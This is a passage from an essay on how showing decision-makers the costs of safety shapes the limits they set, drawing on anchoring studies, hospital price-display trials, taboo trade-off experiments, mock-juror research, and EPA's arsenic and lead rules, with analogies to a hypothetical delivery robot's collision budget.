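Software for choosing between conflicting goals often shows the user one attainable outcome, asks for a reaction, and uses it to calculate another. *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) tested whether the first outcome shown influences the one the user finally chooses. Participants solved a problem with three objectives using two methods. In free search, users explore the attainable outcomes as they like. In the Zionts–Wallenius method, the program proposes tradeoffs and uses the answers to narrow down how much weight the user gives each objective.

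The starting point influenced people's final choice when they used the Zionts–Wallenius method. In free search its effect was not statistically significant, though it may still have had one. Buchanan and Corner suggest that the structure of the method determines how strongly people anchor on the starting point. If they are right, a safety team should let officials move freely along the curve instead of leading them from an initial budget through a series of yes-or-no questions.

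Knowing the harm protects against these effects only if the estimate of harm is sound. In *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, Rezaei found anchoring among university students in two common procedures for asking people how much each attribute matters. An official asked "is a collision worth more or less than 5 units of reward?" may therefore give a lower figure than one asked about 20. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* examines the same problem when an analyst supplies the starting point, and proposes counter-anchoring as a remedy. For the robot, an analyst could ask the official twice, starting once from a low figure and once from a high one, and treat a large gap between the answers as a warning of anchoring.

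Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues (2010), in *NAUTILUS method*, changed where the search starts. Most interactive methods move from one point on the frontier to another, so improving one objective requires a loss in another. People don't react to gains and losses symmetrically, and someone who dislikes losses may stop near where they began. NAUTILUS instead begins at the nadir, an artificial point that combines the worst value of each objective found on the frontier. The user indicates which improvements matter most, and each step improves every objective until the search reaches the frontier.

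For the delivery robot, the nadir is 8 collisions and a reward of 60. An official who starts there and wants a budget of 2 collisions could first move halfway, to 5 collisions and a reward of 67.5, and then to 2 collisions and a reward of 75. Both steps reduce harm and raise reward. An official who started on the frontier, at 8 collisions and a reward of 92, would have to give up 17 units of reward to reach the same budget.

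Miettinen and colleagues describe NAUTILUS as especially suitable for avoiding unwanted anchoring, for example in negotiations. They illustrate it with an example, which can't show that people who use it anchor less. The nadir is also a starting point, and it depends on the range of budgets. If the manufacturer leaves out the budget of 8, the search begins at 4 collisions instead, and a final limit of 4 no longer looks like an improvement in safety.

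In *NAUTILUS framework*, Miettinen and Ruiz (2016) present the wider family of methods as a move towards "trade-off-free interaction". The tradeoff still exists, but an official who arrives at a limit of 2 collisions may not experience giving up the 11 extra units of reward available at 4 as a loss. This could stop an exaggerated fear of losing performance from weakening a strict limit, but it could equally leave a needlessly strict limit in place, because the official never has to consider how much reward it sacrifices.

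### Showing clinicians the price of a test

Some evidence about real decisions comes from hospitals, where clinicians often order laboratory tests without knowing what they cost. Some researchers hoped that displaying the price would reduce unnecessary testing. *Impact of Providing Fee Data on Laboratory Test Ordering* (Feldman, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) describes a controlled trial at one hospital in which the ordering system displayed fees for some tests but not others.

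The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reported that orders for tests with displayed fees fell from 3.72 to 3.40 per patient per day, or about 9%. Orders for the 31 tests without displayed fees rose by nearly 6%. The hospital saved about $400,000 in laboratory charges over six months.

A larger trial, known as PRICE, didn't reproduce this result. Sedrak, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a Price Transparency Intervention in the Electronic Health Record*, randomly divided 60 laboratory tests into two groups at three hospitals in Philadelphia. For one group, the ordering screen displayed the fee allowed by Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. The trial lasted a year and used the previous year as a baseline. It included more than 98,000 patients, according to Penn Medicine's *Displaying lab test costs in electronic health records doesn't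 deter doctors*. Displaying the fees didn't significantly change the number of tests per patient per day or the total fees.

Because Sedrak and colleagues randomised tests, not clinicians, the same doctor saw prices for some tests and not for others. Seeing some prices could have led doctors to order fewer tests of both kinds, and comparing the two groups of tests would not have revealed this. Orders stayed almost constant in both groups, so a large general effect is unlikely.

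This result may have occurred because many clinicians never saw the price when it could have affected their decision. At one of the hospitals, 91% of the junior doctors who took part in interviews or similar research blamed unnecessary testing on the habit of entering a repeating daily order when a patient arrives. The doctor sees the price once, and the test then repeats every day. Orders did fall for patients who spent time in intensive care, where decisions change quickly and doctors may rely less on repeating orders. Copying a safety budget from one version of a system to the next is similar to using a repeating order, because nobody has to look at the price again.

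Sedrak and colleagues also found that displaying fees slightly reduced orders for the most expensive quarter of tests and slightly increased orders for the cheapest quarter. They suggest that doctors had overestimated the price of cheap tests and underestimated the price of expensive ones. If so, the doctors behaved much as the optimistic view of the reward–cost frontier predicts, ordering more of the tests that were cheaper than they had expected and fewer of those that were more expensive. This evidence is only suggestive because the effects were small and came from subgroups, and nobody had measured the doctors' beliefs beforehand.

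European studies seem more favourable to price displays, especially the shorter studies. *The effect of displaying laboratory test prices on physicians' ordering behaviour* (Roedbro and Jervelund, 2025) reviewed five of them. All five reported reductions in tests or spending, and four had at least one statistically significant result. The reductions ranged from 10.7% to 22% in the three studies that lasted two months, and from 3.7% to 6.1% in the two longer ones. Doctors may gradually stop noticing the prices, but the studies also took place in different countries and kinds of clinic, so duration may not explain the difference.

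The designs were also weak. Most of the studies only compared one period with another, so a change in the patients could look like an effect of the price. In a French intensive care unit, tests per admission fell from 13.6 to 11.1 after staff began to see prices, but the average stay also fell from 10 days to 7. Based on these averages, tests per day rose from about 1.4 to 1.6, so patients may have had fewer tests only because they left sooner.

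The result can also depend on the method of analysis. Roedbro and Jervelund list a statistically significant 6.1% fall in orders among Dutch general practitioners. In the report of that study, *Effect of a price display intervention on laboratory test ordering behavior*, Muris and colleagues (2021) compared the change with an earlier upward trend and found that the overall effect was not statistically significant, though one subgroup showed a significant decrease.

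Together, the trials suggest that showing clinicians a price has a small effect on their decisions, and sometimes none. This is some evidence against the idea that a vivid number outweighs every other consideration. However, the clinicians neither paid for the tests nor kept the savings, while an executive may have revenue that depends on a loose limit. They also made thousands of small decisions, whereas a safety budget may be a single decision that people debate for weeks.

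The most serious gap is that none of the five European studies measured patient safety. A laboratory test is partly a safety measure, since it can detect a dangerous illness, so fewer tests could mean less waste or more missed diagnoses. Roedbro and Jervelund call for research on this, as do Muris and colleagues. The ordering screens also showed the price of a test but not how much it would help the patient, like the robot's table without its harm column. The researchers measured success mainly by how much testing or money the hospitals saved. A trial that bears directly on safety would also have to count missed diagnoses.

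### Trading money against a life

People can also object to the comparison itself. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied sacred values, which a community treats as too important to weigh against ordinary goods. In their terms, trading a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a life for money, is a taboo trade-off. Choosing between two sacred values, such as one life and another, is a tragic trade-off.

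In one experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver, or spend the $1 million the operation would cost on equipment and salaries instead. In the tragic version, he had only one liver for two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues also varied whether Robert decided quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Participants rated the decision on scales from 1 to 7, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage.

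| What Robert had to weigh | Average outrage after a quick, easy decision | Average outrage after a long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money against a life | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One life against another | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants judged Robert more favorably for thinking at length when he weighed one life against another, but less favorably when he weighed a life against money. The effect of long thought about money was large even when he made the choice most people approved of, which was to save Johnny. Average outrage was 1.51 when he made that choice quickly and about 3.4, inferred from the reported averages, when he made it after long deliberation. Participants were therefore punishing him partly for considering the money at all.

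Officials might face a similar backlash for consulting a safety curve. The comparison is imperfect because participants could also tell from Robert's long deliberation that he found the choice difficult, whereas an official could consult a table of prices and decide in a minute.

Weighing lives against money can also change how people behave afterwards. Participants who had read the taboo version were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign (an average of 4.88 out of 7) than those who had read the tragic one (4.06). Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, an attempt to reaffirm one's values after considering something forbidden. It suggests that an official might tighten a limit after studying how much performance it sacrifices, even if nobody else learns that they did so. But a sympathetic reader who offers to volunteer is in a different position from an official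 who must give up real performance, and the story of a dying child may have encouraged volunteering for other reasons.

People differ in which comparisons they find offensive. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 127 students from American political groups about buying and selling votes, body organs, adoption rights and the like. Average outrage was 4.48 for these trades and 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as food and housing. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected strongly, while libertarians hardly objected. A safety team or company board may also be unrepresentative of the public that later judges its decision.

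Wording matters too. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. For instance, someone could point out that the million dollars in Robert's hospital could have bought equipment that saved other patients, which would make the choice one of lives against lives. The robot's manufacturer could likewise describe the reward as profit or as medicine delivered to people who can't leave home. The second description gives the official relevant information if the robot really does carry medicine, but if it mostly carries takeaway meals, the description just makes a loose limit seem noble.

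### Jurors who punish the calculation

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether such reactions affect judgements of companies. Almost 500 jury-eligible American adults each considered a car accident. The accounts differed in whether and how the carmaker had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its expected benefit. Participants were more likely to award punitive damages, which punish a company beyond compensating the victim, if the company had made the comparison. This was true even when the analysis was sound and followed methods that government agencies use.

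Jurors imposed a larger penalty on a company that valued lives more highly in its analysis. Viscusi's explanation is that they used the company's figure as an anchor when setting the penalty. This creates a perverse incentive. A company that assigns a higher value to life will find more safety improvements worthwhile, so it would be safer than a competitor that used a lower value, but it could face a harsher penalty when something went wrong.

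Viscusi describes a six-year-old boy who died in 1994 when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi argues that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with the death of a particular child, when they should consider how many vehicles need the part to prevent one death. If the latch saved one life in every ten million vans, it would cost about $5 million per life saved. If it saved one in every million, it would cost about $600,000 per life saved and be much harder to refuse.

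The case also shows why a juror might reasonably object to an analysis. The lawyers for the boy's family accused Chrysler of comparing the bad publicity and lost sales from admitting the defect with the expense of fighting lawsuits. If they were right, Chrysler had counted only the harm that would cost it money. Punishing a company for that is different from punishing it for fairly comparing costs and lives.

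Another defence of the jurors is that an analysis proves the company knew about the danger. People usually blame someone who knowingly takes a risk more than someone who failed to notice it. Viscusi replies that liability should depend on the safety decision, not on whether the company analysed it. I find his reply convincing when the analysis is sound and supports the decision...

but less so for one that ignores the victims, because there the analysis is evidence of how the company reached a bad decision.

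These were individual answers to hypothetical cases, whereas a real jury hears both sides and deliberates. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how lawyers presented the analysis. Model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards didn't help, because participants couldn't or wouldn't follow them.

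Expertise may help more. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared almost 500 potential jurors with a sample of state judges and found that the judges were less likely to hold mistaken beliefs about risk or to think that only zero risk is acceptable. Specialist regulators may therefore react differently to a company's safety curve than newspaper readers would.

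### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known example of this kind of analysis is a Ford memo from the 1970s. In the common account, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the fuel tank in its Pinto cars, and so decided not to fix it. MacCoun repeats the central part of this account in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi, writing that Ford rejected an $11 safety alteration to each Pinto based on a cost–benefit analysis. He argues that the public anger over this makes Viscusi's results unsurprising.

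Ford prepared the memo for the federal road-safety regulator to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The Pinto became notorious for fires after rear-end collisions, but the memo estimated the rule's costs and benefits for cars and light trucks across the American industry. It valued deaths by their cost to society, not by what Ford expected to pay victims.

This correction doesn't clear Ford of blame for the Pinto's design, because the company could have made a bad decision about the fuel tank without this memo. The memo is evidence that Ford used a cost–benefit analysis to argue for a weaker rule, not that it decided to let Pinto drivers burn. That purpose is a reason to check Ford's figures for selective reporting.

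### Stricter limits or fewer written analyses

A company that expects this kind of anger can respond by making its products safer, which courts are supposed to encourage. Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that liability can improve safety by penalising companies that provide less of it than would be efficient. If executives expect a jury to see the price of every improvement they rejected, they may approve some they would otherwise refuse. The resulting limit could be better or worse than the original one, depending on whether the company had been too lax.

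The company can also stop writing the analysis down. Suppose a safety analysis would improve its decisions by $2 million but carries a 1% chance of adding $250 million to a jury's award. The expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the company saves money by not doing the analysis. Its products are no safer, and its engineers may miss cheap improvements the analysis would have revealed. The Manhattan Institute's *Punitive Damages and the Public Interest*, an announcement of a talk by Viscusi, summarises his similar concern that large awards may undermine companies' ability to balance risks and costs.

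The juror experiments make both responses plausible, but they measured jurors' behaviour, not companies'. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to compare companies' internal records and safety decisions before and after a large award. The second response would be hard to detect, because a company that stops writing analyses leaves few records to compare. The company still has to set a limit, but outsiders can't check how much harm it assumed or how much money it saved.

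## Arsenic in water and lead in petrol: two limits set with the costs in view

American regulators often have to publish their safety calculations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published estimates of costs and benefits before two much-discussed decisions. In 1985 it cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10. In 2001 it cut the arsenic allowed in drinking water from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. The lead limit was as strict as EPA had proposed, but the arsenic limit was twice the 5 micrograms it had proposed the year before. EPA could also measure the harm from lead far better than the harm from arsenic.

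### A power to stop short of the feasible level

Natural arsenic in rocks and soil gets into wells, and drinking enough of it over many years raises the risk of several kinds of cancer. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA first sets a health goal. The goal for arsenic is zero, because EPA had too little evidence to identify a dose without cancer risk. EPA then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as feasible, considering the available technology and the costs to large water systems. It judged 3 micrograms per litre feasible for arsenic.

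In 1996 Congress also required EPA to compare the benefits and costs of each limit it considers, including those it can't express in money. If the benefits of the feasible level don't justify the costs, EPA may choose a weaker limit, namely the one that reduces health risks the most while its benefits still justify its cost. EPA had used this power only once before the arsenic limit, for uranium in December 2000.

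Under this law, an analysis of costs and benefits can only keep the strictest feasible limit or weaken it. If the benefits at 3 justify the costs, the limit stays at 3, and if they don't, EPA may set a higher limit. This alone doesn't make the decision a bad one, because the strictest feasible limit can be a poor choice, as it was for the delivery robot that never left the depot.

### The price of each step from 50 to 3

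EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001), which announced the final limit, gives costs and benefits for four options. The figures in the table below come from that notice, except for the last column, which is the extra cost of each step divided by the extra cancer cases EPA expected it to prevent. Money is in millions of 1999 dollars, and annual costs assume a 3% discount rate. The first step starts from the old limit of 50.

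| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Total cost per year | Total quantified benefit per year | Extra cost of this step | Extra benefit of this step | Extra cost per extra cancer case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.8 | 66.2–75.3 | 66.8 | 66.2–75.3 | 3.4–3.5 |
| 10 | 180.4 | 139.6–197.7 | 113.6 | 73.4–122.4 | 3.2–6.2 |
| 5 | 414.8 | 191.1–355.6 | 234.4 | 51.5–157.9 | 5.3–17.1 |
| 3 | 697.8 | 213.8–490.9 | 283.0 | 22.7–135.4 | 7.4–46.4 |

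EPA's *Technical Fact Sheet* (2001) rounds the figures for the final limit to $181 million a year in costs and $140–198 million in quantified benefits.

To calculate the benefits, EPA valued each death avoided at $6.1 million, based on studies of the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs. No estimate existed of what people would pay to avoid a non-fatal cancer, so EPA used an estimate for chronic bronchitis, $607,000. At a limit of 10, EPA expected to prevent 21.3 to 29.8 deaths and 16.1 to 25.9 non-fatal cancers a year. The higher counts give annual benefits of about $198 million (29.8 × $6.1 million + 25.9 × $607,000).

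The price of safety rises steeply at stricter limits, as the theory of the reward–cost frontier predicts. Lowering the limit from 50 to 20 costs about $2.2 million a year per microgram, while lowering it from 5 to 3 costs about $142 million. Much of this increase arises because stricter limits affect more water systems. A limit of 10 would raise bills for about 3 million households, and a limit of 3 for about 11 million. Each microgram cut at the stricter limits therefore also protects more people, so the cost per cancer case avoided is a better measure of the price.

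EPA published the average cost per cancer case prevented for each arsenic limit. At 5 micrograms per litre, the average was between $4.1 million and $8.1 million, but this includes the cheaper reductions that a looser limit would also achieve. An official choosing between 10 and 5 needs the cost of the additional cases prevented by the stricter limit, which was between $5.3 million and $17.1 million each.

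Counting only the quantified benefits, the first step, down to 20, roughly breaks even. The step from 20 to 10 has a net cost of $40 million a year if the risk is at the low end of EPA's range and a net benefit of $9 million if it is at the high end. The step from 10 to 5 has a net cost at both ends, between $77 million and $183 million a year, and the step from 5 to 3 has a larger one. EPA concluded that neither 3 nor 5 was justified.

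The annual cost also depends on the discount rate. EPA preferred 3%, while the White House budget office's standard rate was 7%. At 7%, the limit of 10 costs $206 million a year, and all four options cost more than the top of their benefit ranges.

### Harm without a number

EPA's dollar estimate of the benefits included only bladder and lung cancer. EPA listed skin, kidney, liver, prostate and nasal cancers as other possible harms, along with damage to the heart, lungs, immune system, nerves and hormones. It left these out of the estimate, although the law required it to consider them.

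At the midpoints of EPA's ranges, a limit of 20 has a net benefit of $4 million a year and a limit of 10 has a net loss of $12 million. An official who considered only the quantified costs and benefits could reasonably have chosen 20. EPA chose 10, partly because it thought the unquantified benefits might be substantial.

At the midpoint, tightening the limit from 20 to 10 costs about $16 million a year more than the value of preventing the counted cancers. For tightening from 10 to 5, the gap is about $130 million a year. Choosing 10 therefore makes sense if preventing the uncounted harms is worth at least $16 million a year in the first step and less than $130 million in the second. At $6.1 million per death, $130 million is equivalent to about 21 deaths a year, so 5 would have been the better limit if arsenic between 5 and 10 micrograms caused that many extra deaths nationwide from heart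 disease and the uncounted cancers.

EPA's explanation of its decision doesn't include this break-even calculation. EPA cites the uncounted harms as a reason to think the benefits of a limit of 10 are larger than the table shows, but counting those harms would also have raised the benefits of limits of 5 and 3. With a break-even figure, doctors could have debated whether 21 deaths was plausible, even though nobody could estimate the number precisely.

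The harm that EPA did count was uncertain too. EPA's main evidence came from 42 villages in Taiwan, where the wells contained much more arsenic than most American water. Researchers knew the arsenic level in each village's wells but not how much each person had drunk, so they assigned everyone in a village the same median level. The villagers also cooked rice and sweet potatoes in the water, got about five times as much arsenic from food as Americans did, and lacked nutrients such as selenium that may protect against cancer. EPA lowered the low end of its risk range to allow for the food and cooking water, but it had no data to adjust for nutrition.

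EPA then had to extend the results to much lower doses. It assumed that risk falls in proportion to the dose, which is cautious because arsenic may do disproportionately little damage at low doses. A study in Utah found no excess of bladder or lung cancer among people who drank moderately contaminated water, but EPA reanalysed the data and found the study too small to rule out the risks estimated from Taiwan.

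EPA also said that the cancer risk remaining at a limit of 10 met its usual target of no more than 1 in 10,000. But its combined estimates of that risk for the average exposed person ranged from 0.63 to 2.99 in 10,000, so the risk met the target only near the bottom of the range. EPA said it hadn't relied directly on the target when choosing the limit.

Other choices in the analysis favoured a stricter limit. Cancers take years to develop, and economists normally give less weight to benefits that arrive later. EPA's scientific advisers recommended this adjustment for the main analysis, but EPA put it in a separate sensitivity analysis, on the grounds that nobody knew how long arsenic cancers take to appear. With a delay of 20 years and a 3% discount rate, the value of the deaths avoided at a limit of 10 falls from $130–182 million a year to as little as $73–103 million. EPA published both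 sets of figures.

### Why the limit moved from 5 to 10

When EPA proposed an arsenic limit of 5 micrograms per litre in June 2000, it had already estimated the costs and benefits and rejected a limit of 3 because of them. Seeing the costs therefore can't by itself explain why EPA raised the proposed limit to 10 micrograms per litre months later.

Between the proposal and the final rule, EPA's central estimate of the costs rose modestly after water companies and others sent in comments. The range for the benefits narrowed but was not clearly lower. The proposal gave a rough range of $19.6 million to $224 million a year for the lung-cancer benefits at a limit of 10, and the final range was $102–135 million.

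EPA also judged the uncertainty differently. It now thought that it had probably overestimated the risk of bladder and lung cancer, given how little anyone knew about how arsenic causes cancer, and gave this as a reason for the higher limit. EPA also mentioned that missing knowledge might have led it to leave out other serious diseases, but this did not persuade it to keep the lower limit it had proposed.

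The cost also fell more heavily on small towns than the national total suggests. At an arsenic limit of 10 micrograms per litre, the average affected household would pay about $32 a year. The average was 86 cents in systems serving more than a million people and $327 in the smallest systems, where a few dozen homes would have to share the cost of a treatment plant. About 97% of the affected systems served fewer than 10,000 people. EPA received comments from more than 1,100 people and organisations, and complaints from small systems may have influenced its decision even where they didn't change the national figures.

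### Three estimates of the same rule

Outside economists and lawyers soon disagreed about whether even a limit of 10 was justified. Sunstein (2001), in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, found that reasonable assumptions could put the benefits between $0 and $560 million a year and the lives saved between 0 and 112. The rule's cost was $181 million, so its benefits could be worth nothing or about three times the cost. Sunstein concluded that there was "no obviously right decision".

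*EPA's Arsenic Rule*, an economic critique, reached a much more confident conclusion, estimating that the rule's costs exceeded its benefits by about $190 million a year. That is more than EPA's entire cost estimate at a 3% discount rate, so the critique must have used a higher cost as well as smaller benefits. It also claimed that the rule would probably kill more people than it saved. The rule would directly save about ten lives a year, but people who pay more for water have less to spend on things like health care, and the critique estimated a net loss of about ten lives after including this effect.

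That last step implies that the rule's cost would cause about twenty deaths a year. No one could identify those deaths individually, though the arsenic deaths are statistical estimates too. The number depends on a general relationship between income and health, which may partly reflect the fact that sick people earn less. It is inconsistent to demand strong evidence of harm from arsenic but accept an indirect estimate of harm from water bills.

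The two analyses also recommended different remedies. Sunstein wanted Congress to let agencies write more targeted rules, which might have meant strict limits in large cities, where treatment was cheap, and looser ones in small towns. The critique found that targeting particular water systems was unlikely to help much, and recommended waiting for better evidence before spending large sums on equipment.

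### Suspension, review and later evidence

The final rule appeared on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. On 20 March, EPA announced that it would reassess the science and the costs, and it later postponed the rule's effective date to February 2002. In July it published a second *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations; Arsenic and Clarifications to Compliance* (2001), which invited comments on limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20 micrograms per litre. Water systems already had until 2006 to meet the new limit, so the delay mattered mainly because it let EPA reconsider the limit.

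The reviews gave little support to a weaker limit. According to Morgan and Simon (2014), in *National primary drinking water regulation for arsenic*, EPA's drinking-water advisory council found the cost estimate credible given the data and models available. The National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001) concluded that the cancer risks were higher than EPA had estimated in January. At the end of October, EPA announced that it would keep the limit of 10.

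Morgan and Simon, both economists at EPA, later compared the predicted costs with what some water systems had paid. They had no representative national data, so they used 50 projects in which EPA had tested treatment equipment, mostly in small communities. In 42 of the 49 projects they could plot, building the equipment cost less than at least one of EPA's three cost curves had predicted. This test is easy to pass because a project could cost more than two of the curves predicted and still be among the 42.

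A closer comparison was possible for only four projects, which used technologies that EPA had modelled in detail. EPA's predicted construction costs ranged from 12% too low to 69% too high. Its predicted running costs were 19% to 58% too low in all four cases. Morgan and Simon emphasise that these results can't show whether EPA overestimated the national cost.

Cost estimates can go out of date. EPA's forecast left out iron-based filters, which were still experimental in 2001 but became the most popular treatment. It also left out simple alternatives to treatment, such as mixing contaminated water with cleaner water, which one Arizona utility did for $15,000. But officials in Michigan said that disposing of the waste from some systems often doubled the cost. The test projects may also have been unusually cheap, because manufacturers wanted to show off their products, or unusually expensive,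 because EPA had little time to negotiate.

The arsenic figures show how wrong the estimates would have to be to change the decision. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 would break even if the cost were about a third lower than predicted, with benefits at the top of EPA's range, or 78% lower, with benefits at the bottom. Alternatively, the benefits would have to be 1.5 to 4.6 times EPA's estimates.

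In 2025 a new EPA assessment of inorganic arsenic raised the agency's official estimate of cancer potency about twentyfold. EPA hadn't used the old estimate, a 1980s figure for skin cancer, to calculate the benefits of the 2001 rule, so those benefits were not necessarily twenty times too low. The assessment also linked arsenic to heart disease and diabetes, two of the harms EPA hadn't given a dollar value in 2001. A new analysis with these figures might well favour a limit below 10 parts per billion.

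### Lead and its measured harm

Refiners added lead to petrol because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. Engines released the lead into the air, and people breathed it in or swallowed it with dust. The EPA first limited lead in petrol for health reasons in 1973. New cars also increasingly needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases.

In 1982, under the Reagan administration, EPA considered relaxing the lead limits to help refiners, but after strong objections it instead adopted a limit of 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. EPA's economists then began the analysis behind the 1985 rule. EPA proposed a limit of 0.10 grams per gallon in August 1984 and adopted it in March 1985, effective January 1986.

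By then researchers had good evidence of how petrol affected people. A national health survey had measured lead in Americans' blood between 1976 and 1980, and the average had fallen by more than a third as the amount of lead in petrol fell. This allowed EPA to estimate how many children would no longer have dangerous amounts of lead in their blood if it tightened the limit. EPA's *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985) gave these figures for 1986:

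| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better health in children | 600 |
| Less pollution from other exhaust gases | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits** | **7,821** |
| **Extra refining costs** | **608** |

The benefits were almost thirteen times the costs. The largest benefit came from lower blood pressure, and it was the most disputed because the studies linking blood pressure to lead had only just appeared. EPA therefore also gave the result without it, and the remaining benefits of about $1.9 billion were still three times the costs. The estimated benefits to children were probably too low, since they included savings on medical treatment and extra schooling but not the value to a child of being healthier or more intelligent.

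On EPA's figures, the stricter limit on lead in petrol saved society money even without counting the health benefits. Lead corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs, and the savings on maintenance and fuel came to $1.1 billion, nearly twice the refining costs. These savings depended partly on how many drivers would stop putting leaded petrol in cars designed for unleaded. Refiners still had to pay to meet the limit.

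The analysis probably helped to tighten the limit, since EPA had been considering a weaker one two years earlier, but it is hard to say how much. EPA's leadership changed in 1983 after a scandal over its management, and the blood-lead evidence would have strengthened the case for a stricter limit even without a dollar figure. Refiners also depended less on lead each year as older cars went out of use. To isolate the analysis's effect, we would need a record of the limit that EPA's new leaders favoured just before they saw it.

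### The first lead limits

Supporters of cost–benefit analysis often cite the lead rule as proof that the method can protect health. But Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2005) argue in *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* that it would have blocked the first lead limits in the 1970s. At that time, refiners' costs were fairly easy to estimate, but nobody could say how many children a given reduction in petrol lead would protect. An analyst who counted only established, measurable benefits would have found large costs and very little benefit.

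The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to act against fuel additives that would endanger public health without passing such a test. In 1976 a federal appeals court accepted the agency's judgement that lead was one of these additives, despite the uncertainty. Blood lead then fell, which later allowed analysts to measure the harm. If EPA had needed figures as good as those of 1985 before it could act, it might not have set the limit that made those figures possible.

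This is a serious problem for critics' advice in 2001 to wait for better evidence about arsenic. Waiting can be sensible when research will settle the question anyway, but the most useful evidence about lead came from reducing people's exposure and observing what happened. A regulator that waits for such evidence before tightening a limit may never get it.

The argument about the 1970s is still hypothetical. A careful analyst could have calculated how many children the limit would need to protect to justify its cost, and let officials judge whether that was likely. The analyst might also have noticed the savings on vehicle maintenance, which could be estimated without medical research. The objection is strongest against analyses that count unquantified harms as zero, and weaker against those that report how large the harms would have to be to justify the limit. The arsenic analysis falls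 between these, since EPA took the unquantified harms seriously but never calculated how large they would have to be to justify a limit of 5.

### Other explanations for the difference

Regulators were shown the costs in both decisions. They chose a much stricter limit for lead, whose harm was well measured, but for arsenic, whose harm was poorly measured, they chose a final limit weaker than the proposed one. This is consistent with the idea that decision-makers give measured costs more weight than unmeasured harms, but two cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

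The most obvious alternative explanation is that reducing lead had larger benefits relative to its costs. The savings to motorists alone exceeded the refining costs, so the lead rule would have passed even if EPA had known nothing about children's health. The final reductions in the arsenic limit brought no comparable savings. If the uncounted harms from arsenic below 10 micrograms per litre were small, EPA was right to stop there, and better measurement would have led to the same limit.

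The two laws also differed, so the same table of costs and benefits could have had different effects under each. Under the 1996 amendments, the arsenic analysis was used to decide whether EPA could depart from a strict default. The Clean Air Act had no such default for lead in petrol, so an analysis could support either raising or lowering the limit.

Politics and the distribution of costs may have mattered as much as the figures. The lead rule affected a few hundred refineries, which could trade the right to use lead, so a refinery that found lead expensive to remove could pay another to remove more. The arsenic rule affected about 4,000 water systems. Many were in small towns that had no one to trade with and whose residents would see the cost on their bills.

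The comparison also uses a different starting point for each case. EPA tightened the old lead limit by 91% and the old arsenic limit by 80%, so both analyses accompanied a large gain in safety. The final arsenic limit looks weak only when compared with the proposed 5 micrograms per litre or the feasible 3. EPA may also have proposed 5 as a bargaining position, expecting to settle on a weaker limit.

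The best evidence about the effect of measured harm may come from the arsenic case, where the estimated harm changed while the estimated cost stayed roughly the same. An official who weighed harm against cost should have become more willing to tighten the limit after the National Research Council raised its risk estimate in 2001. EPA kept the limit at 10 micrograms per litre instead of moving back towards 5, although the new estimate may have stopped it from loosening the limit to 20. The larger revision to the risk estimate in 2025 had not changed the limit by late 2026 either, but changing a drinking-water limit takes years, so the delay may reflect slow procedure more than indifference to the new estimate.

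## Cost–benefit review of US rules, from 1981 to the 2026 change at the EPA

The arsenic and lead rules are two among thousands. Every American president since 1981 has required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules before adopting them, so there is a long record of officials setting limits when they knew the estimated costs. The record has no control group, but researchers have studied whether rules became stricter or weaker during White House review.

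President Reagan's order of 1981 told agencies to regulate only where benefits outweighed costs, as far as the law allowed, and one of its stated aims was to reduce the burden of regulation. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with a softer order, under which benefits had to "justify" costs and agencies had to consider effects that are hard to quantify. The procedure stayed much the same. The agency that writes a rule also writes the analysis and sends both to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. A small group there, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), accepts the draft, asks for changes or sends it back. The economists Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, report that OMB reviewed 600 rules in 2006 and accepted 69% with changes and 27% without. (This is Paul Tetlock, not the psychologist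 who studied taboo trade-offs.)

### Twenty-five rules that the White House changed

Defenders of cost–benefit analysis often describe it as neutral, since it should tighten lax rules as readily as it loosens excessive ones. The law professor Driesen tested this in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?* (2006), using all 25 draft rules that Congress's auditors had judged to be significantly affected by OMB. The auditors had examined OMB's reviews of 85 draft rules from the main environmental, health and safety agencies between June 2001 and July 2002. Driesen read the agencies' files and court decisions, interviewed officials, and recorded whether the changes OMB wanted would make each rule stricter or laxer.

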